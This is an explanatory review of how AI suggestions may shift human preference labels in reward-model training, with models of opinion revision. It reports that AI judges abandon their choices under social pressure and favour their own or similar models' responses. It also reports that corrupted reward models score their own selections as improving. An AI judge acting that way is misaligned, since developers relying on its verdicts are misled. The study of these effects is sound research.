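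Wu's experiments on AI judges show that a model can reliably notice when its choice has been swapped and still give in to social pressure. Fifteen language models each chose between two responses, and Wu then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time. In a separate test, Wu correctly named the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model then changed its choice 91.4% of the time. These results may not apply to human annotators, because the judges were language models and could usually reread their first answer.

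Swaps may change human preferences too. Wu cites experiments in which people who unknowingly defended a face they hadn't chosen later tended to choose it, and others in which reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. To test whether this happens with chatbot responses, a researcher could show the pair again after the justification, ask for a fresh choice, and compare the results with those for pairs that had no swap.

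In the human experiment, participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when coin flips would agree on about half. This less prominent result may be the most useful one for understanding drift, because it suggests that many of the choices were close or depended heavily on taste. If people have only a slight reason to prefer A, even a mildly persuasive pick from a model can move them to B.

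### Annotators who contradict themselves

Repeated judgments also indicate how firm people's views are. Earlier, ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reversed or dropped about a third of their preferences after three days, without any suggestion. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in two larger datasets, though these contain ratings from 0 or 1 to 100 rather than choices between two responses.

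Some of the contradictions are extreme. One annotator rated the same exchange three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. In that exchange, a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. Another annotator rated two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0 for harmfulness, though the requests differed mainly in technical wording. Annotators also rated pairs of prompts that one researcher judged equivalent, and 16.7% of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. That figure is based on only three pairs of prompts.

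Such contradictions would matter less if they averaged out across people. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they don't, based on PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rated how harmful it would be for an AI to comply with various prompts. They measured inconsistency by comparing two spreads:

inconsistency = spread of a person's ratings within one theme / expected spread among randomly chosen prompts

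A theme is a type of harm, such as self-harm or loss of privacy, and the spread is the variance. A value near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within the theme as they do overall. Annotators in the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than those in the less consistent half. A project that mixes the two groups will therefore get more permissive labels than one that uses only the more consistent group.

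The researchers simulated panels of five annotators and classified each prompt by whether a majority scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators changes the classification for 18.6% of prompts.

The true figure for filtering may be lower than 18.6%. In the paper's appendix, 17 classifications changed when the panels came from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they came from the less consistent half. If 18.6% refers to the 17 alone, there were about 91 prompts. If it combines both results, there were about 150 prompts, and removing inconsistent annotators changed the classification of only about 11% of them. The measure of consistency is also imperfect. Prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so an annotator who distinguishes carefully between them may look inconsistent.

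The classifications flipped because different people were on the panel. Nobody saw a suggestion or changed their mind, so this isn't drift. An annotator whose ratings are inconsistent can also have stable preferences, since someone in a generous mood may give both responses 20 extra points and still prefer the same one. The result does show that majority labels near the dividing line flip easily. It would be worth testing whether inconsistent annotators also follow suggestions more often. If they do, drift would be concentrated among people who already differ from the rest.

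In the same data, after accounting for traits such as age and politics, Ghafouri and colleagues found that differences between annotators made up about 11% of the remaining variation in inconsistency, while differences between themes made up about half. People were much more inconsistent on some subjects than on others. This is a reason to doubt that one number per person could describe how easily someone is influenced, although influenceability is a different quantity and might behave differently.

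Response order had little effect on people's preferences in two datasets. Annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favoured the second response, but the difference was only 5.1%. In the data behind *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. Position carries no information about quality, so these results may be a rough lower estimate of how much display alone can change preferences. Unlike position, a model's choice gives annotators a reason to change their answer.

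### What changed labels do to a reward model

If a suggestion changes some preference labels, how much this matters depends on what the reward model learns from them. Wu studied this by swapping the winner and loser in a randomly chosen share of 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, then training two reward models on all the pairs. One model had 86 million parameters and the other had 2 billion.

Wu measured the signal as the average score gap between the response people preferred and the one they rejected, across 8,552 test pairs whose labels were unchanged. Swapping 16.3% of the training labels halved the gap for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger one.

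Accuracy, the share of test pairs where the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score, fell only slightly when up to 30% of the labels were swapped. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With half swapped, the data contained no information about what people preferred, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to about chance.

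The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why the two measures diverge. If P is the share of people who prefer A and s is the share of labels swapped at random, the new share P′ is given by:

P′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2s)(P − 0.5)

Random swaps move every pair towards an even split, but they don't reverse the majority unless more than half the labels are swapped. If 73% of people prefer A and a quarter of the labels are swapped, 62% of labels still favour A. The score gap that fits the labels falls from 1 to 0.47, but a reward model that learned these shares exactly would still rank A first and lose no accuracy.

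This calculation also implies that the gap should halve by the time a quarter of labels are swapped, or sooner. In Wu's larger model, it didn't halve until 32.6% were swapped, so that model can't have been fitting the shares exactly. The two thresholds therefore depend on the particular models and training runs as well as on the labels, and neither is a safe limit for other projects. Wu notes that commercial reward models are usually even larger and may tolerate more corruption.

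A smaller gap is not always harmful. Developers usually train a language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The equations in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imply that halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so a developer could compensate by halving the penalty. A change in how the reward model ranks responses would be more serious.

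Wu also found signs of this. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model preferred a different response from the model trained on clean labels on 11.3% of test pairs, even though accuracy fell by less than one point. Some pairs must have gone from wrong to right, offsetting many of those that went from right to wrong. With 30% of labels swapped, the disagreement rose to 20.4%. Some of this disagreement may be ordinary variation between training runs, which can produce different rankings from identical data.

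To test the practical consequences, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu then used the corrupted reward models to select the best responses and a clean one to score the selections. The benefit of selecting shrank as corruption increased and vanished at 50%. Yet every corrupted model gave its own selections higher scores as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think selection was working.

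### Which labels change

Drift is unlikely to affect all pairs equally. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were less likely to repeat slight preferences than strong ones, so it seems reasonable to expect suggestions to have the most effect on close pairs too. (Wu's AI judges were also more likely to accept a false account of their choice when their preference was weak, though he inferred weakness from whether the judge disagreed with the human label.)

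Wu therefore ran another test in which he again swapped 30% of labels but chose them by score gap. When he swapped the pairs with the smallest gaps, the signal nearly disappeared in both reward models. The smaller model disagreed with the clean model on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. When he swapped the pairs with the largest gaps, it disagreed on 23%, and most of the signal remained.

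This result is alarming for anyone who expects drift on close pairs, but it is also puzzling, because swapping labels on clear pairs should do more damage. If people split 52 to 48 on a pair, reversing the labels gives a split of 48 to 52, which should hardly matter. Reversing a 95 to 5 split trains the model to prefer the response that almost everyone rejected.

Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. This seems incomplete. Training makes only small adjustments for pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently, but swapping the label on a clear pair turns the model's confident prediction into a large error, which leads to a large adjustment. Until someone repeats the experiment and works out the cause, it is better to treat the finding as a warning than as a rule about which labels matter.

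### Why drift differs from random swaps

Random swaps have no favourite. A suggestion does, and this changes what happens to the reward model. Imagine a pair where 40% of people prefer a long answer and 60% prefer a short one. The table compares two ways of changing 15% of the labels:

| Change to the labels | Share preferring the long answer | Score gap (long minus short) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −0.41 |
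| 15% of labels, chosen at random, swapped | 43% | −0.28 |
| 15% of labels moved from short to long | 55% | +0.20 |

The random swaps weaken the preference for the short answer, while the suggestion reverses it. Collecting more labels in the same way would therefore help only with the random swaps.

The effect of drift in the labels depends on its direction as well as its size. If the suggestions mostly agree with the majority, score gaps will grow, and the labels would look better by Wu's measure than they did before. Comparing Wu's 16.3% with the 15-point shift that Jain and colleagues found in fact-checking therefore doesn't show that drift of that size would make a small reward model lose nearly half its signal.

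Small shifts in one direction can also have large effects after further training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case in which some annotators' preferences shift enough to move the overall split on a pair from 50% to 53%. The fitted score gap rises by about 0.12. If a language model is then trained to its ideal optimum, the odds of its producing the favoured response instead of the other are multiplied by:

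e^(0.12 / λ)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point. When λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. The numbers are illustrative, and real training does not reach the optimum.

In Wu's experiment, even random label swaps raised the correlation between the reward model's scores and response length, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. The model seems to have relied more on length when the labels were less informative. If the suggestions also favoured long answers, they would add to this tendency.

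AI judges appear to have preferences that differ from people's. Three models in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* agreed with people around 70% of the time and with each other around 80%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after accounting for how accurate those models are. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge favoured its own model's answers, and neither the answers' quality nor their position explained this.

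Not every judge favours responses from related models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found a preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points for related models in nine of twelve combinations of judge and writer. But GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points while marking down those of an older GPT-4 by 7.0, and a Llama model slightly marked down its own. A project therefore can't tell which responses a judge will favour just from knowing who made the judge.

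In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared a chatbot's answers with and without its memory of them. When the chatbot had ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer that used memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time, and otherwise considered the two about the same. AI judges and reward models chose the answers with memory substantially more often than people did. If the participants had seen those choices and followed some of them, training on their labels would have rewarded chatbots for bringing up personal details that users didn't particularly want.

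A developer might not notice such a change in the usual accuracy figures. Even when Wu tested his reward models on labels he had not altered, their accuracy fell very little. Most projects test on a portion of their own labels, and if annotators saw suggestions for those pairs too, the test labels will have shifted in the same direction as the training labels. Accuracy could then rise, because an AI judge's consistent preferences are easier for a reward model to learn than people's varied ones.

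## Weighted-averaging models of opinion revision

Predicting drift on pairs that nobody has labelled yet requires a rule for how far a given person will move when they see a given suggestion. The usual candidate comes from research on groups, specifically the DeGroot model, in which people hold numerical opinions and repeatedly replace them with a weighted average of their own opinion and other people's. An annotator looking at one AI model's answer is a very small case of this, but the formula and the conditions it needs to work come from the full model.

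### Repeated averaging in a group

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo guess how many sweets are in a jar. Ana guesses 70, Ben 49 and Cleo 28. They hear each other's guesses and revise their own, using these weights:

| Person revising | Weight on Ana's guess | Weight on Ben's guess | Weight on Cleo's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cleo | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each row sums to one. Ana treats all three guesses equally, while Ben and Cleo each split their attention between Ana and themselves. In general, if w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j, and x_j(t) is person j's opinion after t rounds, then:

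x_i(t + 1) = w_i1 x_1(t) + w_i2 x_2(t) + … + w_in x_n(t)

The weights stay the same in every round, a feature that Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, includes in his statement of the basic idea. In the first round, Ana moves to (70 + 49 + 28) / 3 = 49, Ben to 59.5 and Cleo to 49. They then average these new guesses, and so on:

| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 49 | 28 |
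| 1 | 49 | 59.5 | 49 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 54.3 | 49 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 50.8 |
| 4 | 52.0 | 52.6 | 51.3 |
| Limit | 52 | 52 | 52 |

They end up at 52, although the plain average of their first guesses was 49. Ana's high guess counts for more because both of the others listen to her. We can work out how much more without going through the rounds. If v_j is the share of the final consensus that comes from person j's first opinion, then:

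v_j = v_1 w_1j + v_2 w_2j + … + v_n w_nj

The formula implies that people have a lot of long-run influence if other influential people listen to them. For Ben, v_Ben = v_Ana/3 + v_Ben/2, so his share is two-thirds of Ana's. Cleo's share is also two-thirds of Ana's. Since the shares must sum to one, they are 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7, which gives 30 + 14 + 8 = 52.

Not every group reaches a consensus. Think of a core as a set of people who all influence one another, directly or through other members, and who listen to nobody outside the set. If everyone gives their own opinion at least some weight, opinions always settle down. They settle on a single value, whatever the starting opinions, if and only if the group has exactly one core. With two cores, each reaches its own consensus, and people who listen to both end up somewhere in between. A core can also be one person who listens to nobody. (Without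 any weight on their own opinions, people may never settle. Two people who each adopt the other's last opinion will swap for ever.)

The psychologist John French published an early version of this theory in 1956. The mathematician Frank Harary worked out the condition for consensus in a chapter of Dorwin Cartwright's edited volume *Studies in Social Power* (1959). He noticed that the arithmetic was the same as for Markov chains in probability theory, so he could use existing theorems about them. His chapter includes a three-person example with long-run shares of 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, nearly the same as Ana, Ben and Cleo's. The statistician Morris DeGroot gave the model its general form in 1974, and Friedkin and Johnsen (1997) trace their theory of social influence back to all three.

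### One person and one displayed answer

With one person and one source, the model shrinks to:

new = old + a × (source − old)

Here a is influenceability, the weight the person gives to the source, and 1 − a is the weight they give to their own first answer. Someone who first guesses 40, sees 60 and has an influenceability of 0.25 will move to 45.

French had a reason for expecting people to behave like this. He imagined two forces that work rather like springs. One pulls the person towards the source and weakens as they get closer to it. The other pulls them back towards their first opinion and strengthens as they move away. They stop where the two balance:

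p × (source − new) = q × (new − old)

Solving this for the new opinion gives the formula above, with a = p / (p + q). In French's main version the forces were equally strong, so anyone with a single source moved halfway. Harary let each person have their own value, which he thought was probably closer to reality, so the idea of one influenceability number per person is at least as old as his chapter.

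One of the main doubts about weighted-averaging models is that a weight measured with one source may not apply to another. A footnote in Cartwright's volume suggests that a person's reluctance to change their mind may be equally strong against every source, but that resistance provoked by a particular source's behaviour will vary. People also differ in how much power they have over a given listener, for example because the listener likes some of them more.

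Turning the formula round gives a way to measure influenceability:

a = (new − old) / (source − old)

Psychologists who study advice use the same ratio and call it the weight of advice. For the person who went from 40 to 45 after seeing 60, it is 5/20, or 0.25. A value above 1 means the person moved past the source's answer, and a negative value means they moved away from it.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the first answer is close to the source's. People's answers vary a little for no particular reason, and the formula divides this variation by the gap. Suppose someone's second guess is two sweets higher than it would otherwise be. This raises the measured value from 0.25 to 0.35 if the gap is 20, but from 0.25 to 1.25 if the gap is two. If the first answer equals the source's, the ratio is undefined, though the person may still change their answer.

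Coarse scales make this worse. On a five-point preference scale, an annotator who finds A slightly better and sees the suggestion "A much better" is one step away from it. They can keep their label, which gives a weight of 0, or move one step, which gives a weight of 1, but no label would give a weight of 0.25.

Random variation can also make people seem influenced when they are not. If someone's first guess is unusually far from the source by chance, their second guess will probably be closer even if they ignore the source. Suppose each guess has a random error of about five and people's underlying opinions are about ten away from the source. Even if nobody is influenced, fitting a single value of a to everyone's changes by least squares will give about 25 / (100 + 25), or 0.2. This is another reason to have a control group.

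### People who hold on to their first opinion or ignore distant ones

In the DeGroot model, people revise their current opinion and give no separate weight to their first one. If someone with an influenceability of 0.25 keeps seeing the same answer, their opinion moves a quarter of the remaining distance toward it each time and eventually converges on it. Many people would presumably stop short of the answer.

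The Friedkin–Johnsen model allows for this by keeping the first opinion in the formula for good:

new = s × [(1 − b) × current + b × source] + (1 − s) × first

Here s is how open the person is to influence, and b is the weight they give the source when they are open to it. If s is 1, this is the DeGroot model. If s is less than 1, their initial opinion always keeps some weight. A group of such people can then settle into disagreement even if everyone listens to everyone else.

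In the Hegselmann–Krause model, the best-known bounded-confidence version of the DeGroot model, people average only opinions within a certain distance of their own, so groups can split into clusters that no longer affect each other. When there is one person and one source, the person follows the ordinary averaging formula if the source's opinion is close enough to their own, and otherwise keeps their original opinion.

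The table shows what each model predicts for someone who starts at 40 and repeatedly sees 60. It uses a = 0.25 for the DeGroot model, s = b = 0.5 for Friedkin–Johnsen, and a maximum distance of 15 for bounded confidence.

| Times the person has seen the answer | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Bounded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| 2 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 40 |
| 3 | 51.6 | 46.6 | 40 |
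| Very many | 60 | 46.7 | 40 |

After one showing, the first two models make the same prediction whenever a equals s × b, so an experiment in which annotators see each suggestion once can't distinguish between them. This hardly matters for ordinary preference labelling, where an annotator usually sees a suggestion only once.

Bounded confidence is easier to test, because showing each annotator a suggestion once is enough if the suggestions vary in how far they are from the annotators' first answers. But the labels have to record how strongly annotators prefer an answer. If annotators only choose A or B, every suggestion that contradicts them is the same distance away, and someone who ignores distant opinions can't be distinguished from someone who ignores all opinions.

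### What averaging assumes

Opinions must be expressed as numbers before they can be averaged. French assumed that they lie on a single continuum "which can be measured with a ratio scale", as Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* quotes him. A ratio scale has a true zero, as length does. The formula doesn't need a true zero, since influenceability comes out the same whether people estimate a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but it does need equal differences to mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

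That is often doubtful even for plain estimates. Suppose someone guesses 100 sweets, sees an estimate of 400 and changes to 200. They have moved a third of the way to 400 on an ordinary scale, but halfway on a logarithmic scale, because 200 is double 100 and 400 is double 200. The choice of scale matters in practice because people's estimates tend to bunch at low values, with a few very high ones. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that a log-normal curve, which has this shape, fitted the first estimates better than a normal curve on most tasks.

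The theory of consensus is little help in choosing a scale. In *On Reaching a Consensus*, Gilardoni and Clayton studied experts who combine probability distributions using logarithms and found essentially the same consensus properties as with ordinary averaging. Predicting the next revision still requires choosing a scale, and a value of *a* estimated on one scale won't apply to the other.

A five-point preference scale can supply numbers if we score "B much better" as −2, "about the same" as 0 and "A much better" as +2, though we don't know whether the steps are equal. If we assume they are, the model predicts that annotators with strong preferences should move further toward an opposing suggestion than those with slight preferences, but be less likely to switch sides. Suppose the suggestion is "A much better". An annotator who strongly prefers B is four steps away and one who slightly prefers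 B is three, so with equal influenceability the first will move further. But the first only crosses over to A if their influenceability is above 1/2, while the second crosses over if it is above 1/3.

This prediction also depends on movement being proportional to distance. If people distrust suggestions that are very different from their own view, the annotator with the strong preference might not move at all.

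The assumption that each person has a stable weight looks the most fragile. In *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks*, Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) describe experiments on the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing other people's. Participants without strong convictions tended to change their estimates, while those who felt they had a good argument for an unusual estimate tended to keep it. The same person could easily have a good argument on one question and none on the next, which adds to the earlier doubts about using one weight per person.

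Finally, the model requires everyone to start with an opinion. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues call this an unattractive feature in *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* and extend the model to groups where only a few people begin with any information. With pre-filled labels, we have no value for "old" in the formula and would have to estimate one from people who labelled the same pair without a suggestion.

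### Averaging compared with Bayesian updating

The main rival to the DeGroot model is Bayesian updating, in which people treat others' opinions as evidence and work out what they imply. For a single revision, the two can be identical. If your guess and the source's are both unbiased, with independent and normally distributed errors, the best combination is a weighted average with:

a = your error variance / (your error variance + the source's error variance)

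If your typical error is 10 and the source's is 5, you should move 10²/(10² + 5²), or 80%, of the way towards the source's answer. If the source's typical error is 20, you should move only 20% of the way. So when someone moves part of the way towards a suggestion, we can't tell whether they have a fixed habit or have judged how reliable the source is. We can distinguish the two by changing the source's reliability, because only a Bayesian would adjust the weight a in response.

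Averaging and Bayesian updating also differ when people hear from each other repeatedly. Someone who keeps averaging counts the same information again each time it is repeated, whereas a Bayesian recognises that they have already taken it into account. Most laboratory experiments test for this second difference.

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) ran such a test with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 university students in Mexico City. Participants sat in groups of seven, each connected to some of the others in a known network. The experimenters chose one of two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with two yellow and five blue. Each participant received a private clue that was right five times in seven and guessed which bag had been chosen. In every later round, they saw the earlier guesses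 of the people they were connected to and guessed again.

The guesses had only two possible values, so participants could not report an average. The researchers therefore used a version of the DeGroot model in which people adopt the majority guess among their own and their neighbours' last guesses, and keep their own if there is a tie. This version predicts that a tight-knit set of people can stay wrong indefinitely. If they all choose the wrong bag, and each has at least as many connections inside the set as outside it, each will see a majority for that bag in every round. Bayesians can sometimes correct the mistake, because they consider what an outsider must have seen to keep disagreeing.

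Where Bayesians would have changed their guesses, 94.6% of these sets stayed stuck in India, compared with 30.3% in Mexico. The researchers estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. The estimate for students has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) later corrected one of the paper's theoretical results, about when it is best to copy a better-informed neighbour, but the correction did not affect the estimates.

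Chandrasekhar and colleagues also cite some evidence from an experiment with real numbers. Groups of four had to estimate the average of everyone's clues and could pass on exact figures. Their final answers counted some clues more than once, as repeated averaging predicts.

A larger experiment fits neither model. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, put people in groups of 18 and gave each a clue that was right 70% of the time. The second round is the most relevant to annotation, because participants had just seen other people's answers for the first time. Both models predict that participants will go with the majority of the guesses they can see, including their own. Participants whose guess was in the minority kept it more often than the models predict, though less often when the majority was larger.

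Giving people extra weight on their own opinion did not fix the DeGroot model, and neither did assuming a mixture of Bayesians and averagers. One problem was that people copied well-informed neighbours too rarely. The researchers then ran new sessions on a network where one central player could see everybody's guesses. This time the central player received no private clue, and everyone knew it. Participants who disagreed with the central player now copied that player more often, apparently because they trusted that the player was passing on what others knew. So how far people moved depended on what they believed about the source as well as on their own habits. Annotators might likewise follow a model's pick more readily if they knew how the model had reached it.

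Participants in all of these experiments answered questions about a fact and were told how reliable the clues were, so the right response can be calculated with Bayes' rule. When a model prefers one condolence message over another, it is much less clear what that preference is evidence of. Many preference pairs therefore have no Bayesian answer to compare people's responses with.

The two-valued guesses are closer to preference labels, but the averaging model is incomplete for this kind of answer. An annotator who prefers B and sees the suggestion "A" has one vote for each option. Under the majority rule, the annotator keeps B when there is a tie, so a single suggestion could never change a label. Unequal weights don't help much, because if people choose whichever option has more weight, anyone with an influenceability above one half will adopt every suggestion and everyone else will adopt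 none. To predict that a person will follow some suggestions and reject others, the model needs a variable behind the label that can change gradually, such as strength of preference or the probability of choosing A.

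## Estimating influenceability and predicting new revisions

A person's answers before and after seeing advice are enough to calculate their influenceability on that question, but predicting how they will revise their answer to a new question is harder. Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016) tried to do this with online guessing games in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*. They believed they were the first to test the predictions of a quantitative model of opinion change on real data. Earlier researchers had checked their models against the same answers they had used to fit them, which can make a complicated model look accurate even if it predicts new answers badly.

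### The guessing games

In 2014, 654 people from the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower joined anonymous groups of six. Each group played 30 games of the same kind, with a different picture each time. In the colour game, players guessed what percentage of the picture was a particular colour. In the counting game, they guessed how many small items the picture contained, which was between 200 and 500, too many to count.

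Every game had three rounds. Players first guessed alone, then saw the other five players' guesses and guessed again. In the last round, they saw everyone's revised guesses and gave a final answer. Accurate guesses earned a bonus in every round.

The researchers left out people who completed 15 games or fewer. They also left out people whose guesses correlated too weakly with the right answers, because a few players had entered random numbers or the same number every time. About 62% of players in the colour game and 68% in the counting game passed both checks, so the results describe people who kept playing and guessed reasonably well. A preference project could also drop people who give up early, but it usually has no right answers to help identify careless annotators.

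### Fitting a value to each player

The researchers estimated influenceability by least squares, which means choosing the value that makes the squared differences between predicted and actual changes add up to as little as possible. For a single round, that value is:

a = sum of (gap × change) / sum of (gap²)

The gap is the group's mean guess minus the player's own, and the change is the player's new guess minus the old one. Suppose a player has gaps of 20, 10 and 2 in three games, and changes her guess by 6, 1 and −2. The least-squares formula gives (120 + 10 − 4) / (400 + 100 + 4), or 0.25. Averaging the three ratios (0.3, 0.1 and −1) would give −0.2, as if she moved away from other people's guesses. Least squares is more sensible because it gives little weight to games with tiny gaps, where the ratio is least reliable.

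After players saw the others' guesses for the first time, their median influenceability was 0.32 in the colour game and 0.34 in the counting game. After the second time, it fell to 0.20 and 0.18. If the group's mean doesn't change, a player with the median values in the colour game first closes 32% of the gap between their guess and the mean, then 20% of what remains, for a total of about 46%. Most players gave their own guess more weight than the group's mean. A few had negative influenceability, perhaps because their guesses were often so close to the mean that any change moved them away from it.

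The group's mean seems to include the player's own guess. If so, the mean of the other five guesses is a fifth further from that guess than the group's mean is, and an influenceability of 0.32 becomes about 0.27 when we measure it against what the player saw on the screen. This small difference matters when comparing these values with those from experiments that show people a single piece of advice.

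The averaging model also assumes that movement is proportional to distance. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues tested this against a curved relationship and found no significant departure from a straight line. This gives the assumption some support, but a test for a curve could miss the sudden cut-off in bounded-confidence models, where people ignore opinions too far from their own.

Players had filled in a short personality questionnaire before the games, but the researchers found no convincing link between influenceability and personality, education or gender. Of the 32 correlations they calculated, three reached the usual threshold for significance, when chance alone would produce one or two. None of the three was larger than 0.14, and none was consistent across both games and both revisions. A developer therefore can't expect to find suggestible annotators with a short personality questionnaire.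 Influenceability, as the games measured it, may also be too noisy or too changeable to correlate with anything.

### Predicting answers that played no part in the fit

The researchers tested the model's predictions using cross-validation. They fitted the model to up to 15 randomly chosen games from a player, then used the six first-round guesses in each of the player's other games to predict the player's final, third-round guess. They repeated this 300 times with different random choices of games.

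They scored each method by its root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. They divided errors in the counting game by five so that both games used a scale of 0 to 100.

The benchmark was the null model, which predicts that nobody changes their answer. The simplest alternative gave every player the same influenceability, with one value for each revision. The researchers estimated these values from half of the players and used them to predict the revisions of the other half. The error was 31% lower than the null model's in the colour game and 18% lower in the counting game, even though the predictions didn't use the earlier behaviour of the player being predicted.

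The null model assumes that nobody ever changes their mind. Giving each player a personal value improved on its predictions only when the researchers had more than five earlier games from that player. With fewer games, the null model was more accurate.

The reason is overfitting, in which a model treats random variation as a real pattern. Suppose a player's true influenceability is 0.3, the group's mean is always 10 points from her initial guess, and her revised guesses vary randomly by about 5 points. After one game, her measured influenceability could easily be −0.2 or 0.8, and the researcher would then apply that value to every new game.

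| How the researcher chooses the player's value | Typical error in the value | Error it adds to a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| From one earlier game | 0.50 | 5.0 points |
| From five earlier games | 0.22 | 2.2 points |
| From 15 earlier games | 0.13 | 1.3 points |
| Assume 0 (the null model) | 0.30 | 3.0 points |
| Assume 0.2, the same as for everyone | 0.10 | 1.0 point |

In this invented example, a personal value beats the null model after three games, but needs more than 25 games to beat a common value that is slightly wrong for this player. For the real players, personal values needed more games to beat the null model, perhaps because the gaps between their first guesses and the group's mean were often smaller. In the colour game, the median gap was only 5.5 points.

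Vande Kerckhove and colleagues also tried a compromise, using a clustering algorithm to find two or more typical pairs of values among half of the players. For each player in the other half, they chose the pair that best fitted that player's earlier games. Deciding whether someone's value is closer to 0.1 or 0.5 takes much less evidence than estimating it precisely. With two typical pairs, this method did slightly better than a common pair once two or three earlier games from the player were available. The researchers recommend two or three pairs, since a fourth made predictions worse in the colour game.

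However, the paper's supplement shows that the improvements from using personal values or two typical pairs, rather than one pair for everyone, were not statistically significant, even with 15 earlier games. The researchers treat this as a reason to prefer the common pair. This is a serious problem for predicting drift with one influenceability number per person, because the best-supported version of the model has no personal numbers.

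Predictions were also less accurate for people with high influenceability. Some of this is unavoidable, since someone who barely changes their answers is easy to predict. But a developer running a labelling project most needs accurate predictions for the people whose labels change most.

### How much of the error is unavoidable

No model can predict people perfectly if they answer the same question differently on different occasions. The researchers estimated the minimum prediction error this inconsistency causes in a separate 2015 experiment with 207 people. Each person played in a group with five simulated players, whose guesses came from real people in the earlier groups. Ten pictures appeared twice, several screens apart, mixed in with ten others that appeared once.

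Suppose a player guesses 40 the first time she sees a picture, and revises this to 46 after seeing the simulated players' guesses. When the picture returns, she guesses 44. The program immediately adds 4 to all five simulated guesses, so that they are exactly as far from hers as before. This time she revises her guess to 52. Her two revised guesses differ by 6, and some of this difference comes from starting 4 points higher. The rest is the unpredictability that the researchers wanted to measure. Their formula is:

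floor² = average of ½ × (difference in revised guesses − λ × difference in first guesses)²

Here λ is the share of the change in starting point that carries through to the revised guess. If λ is 0.67, the player's unexplained difference is 6 − 2.7, or 3.3 points. The formula halves the square of this difference because both revised guesses vary randomly, which makes the square on average twice the variance of one guess.

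The researchers didn't know λ, so they chose the value that gave the lowest floor. Their companion paper, *The unpredictability of human opinion dynamics* (2016), describes this choice as conservative, since with a lower floor, less of the error counts as human unpredictability.

| Prediction of the final guess | Error in the colour game | Error in the counting game |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes (null model) | 11.76 | 11.84 |
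| Everyone has the same influenceability | about 8.1 | about 9.7 |
| Unpredictability floor | 5.35 | 8.23 |

The middle row follows from the reported improvements of 31% and 18%. The researchers conclude that more than two thirds of the model's error is due to human unpredictability. They appear to have divided the floor by the model's error, which gives about 66% and 85%.

This overstates the case, because independent errors combine by adding their squares. If a model has an error of 5 and the floor is 3, its own shortcomings account for an error of 4, not 2. By this arithmetic, human unpredictability accounts for about 43% of the squared error in the colour game and 72% in the counting game. In the colour game, the model's own shortcomings account for an error of about 6.1 points, which is more than the floor.

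By the same arithmetic, the common values removed 66% of the squared error that a perfect model could have removed in the colour game, and 63% in the counting game. That is good for a formula that uses no information about the individual.

The model seems to do less well on mean absolute error, where it scored closer to the null model than to the floor. Squared error gives extra weight to occasional large revisions, so the model may be better at anticipating those than the usual small changes.

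### Whether the floor is in the right place

The floor assumes that players didn't remember their earlier answer when a picture was repeated. If they did, their two answers would be too similar and the floor would be too low. The floor is somewhat low in any case, because the calculation uses the other players' second-round guesses, whereas the model had to predict the final guess from the first round alone. Human unpredictability may therefore explain more of the error than estimated.

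Other problems could make the floor too high. A player might pay less attention to the group as she gets tired, and the calculation would count this as random even though a model could learn it. The floor applies only to models that use the same information (the picture and the guesses), though the researchers state that no model can do better. A model that also used a player's confidence, or how long she had hesitated, might beat it. Annotation software can easily record how long someone takes, so a model of preference labels could use this information too.

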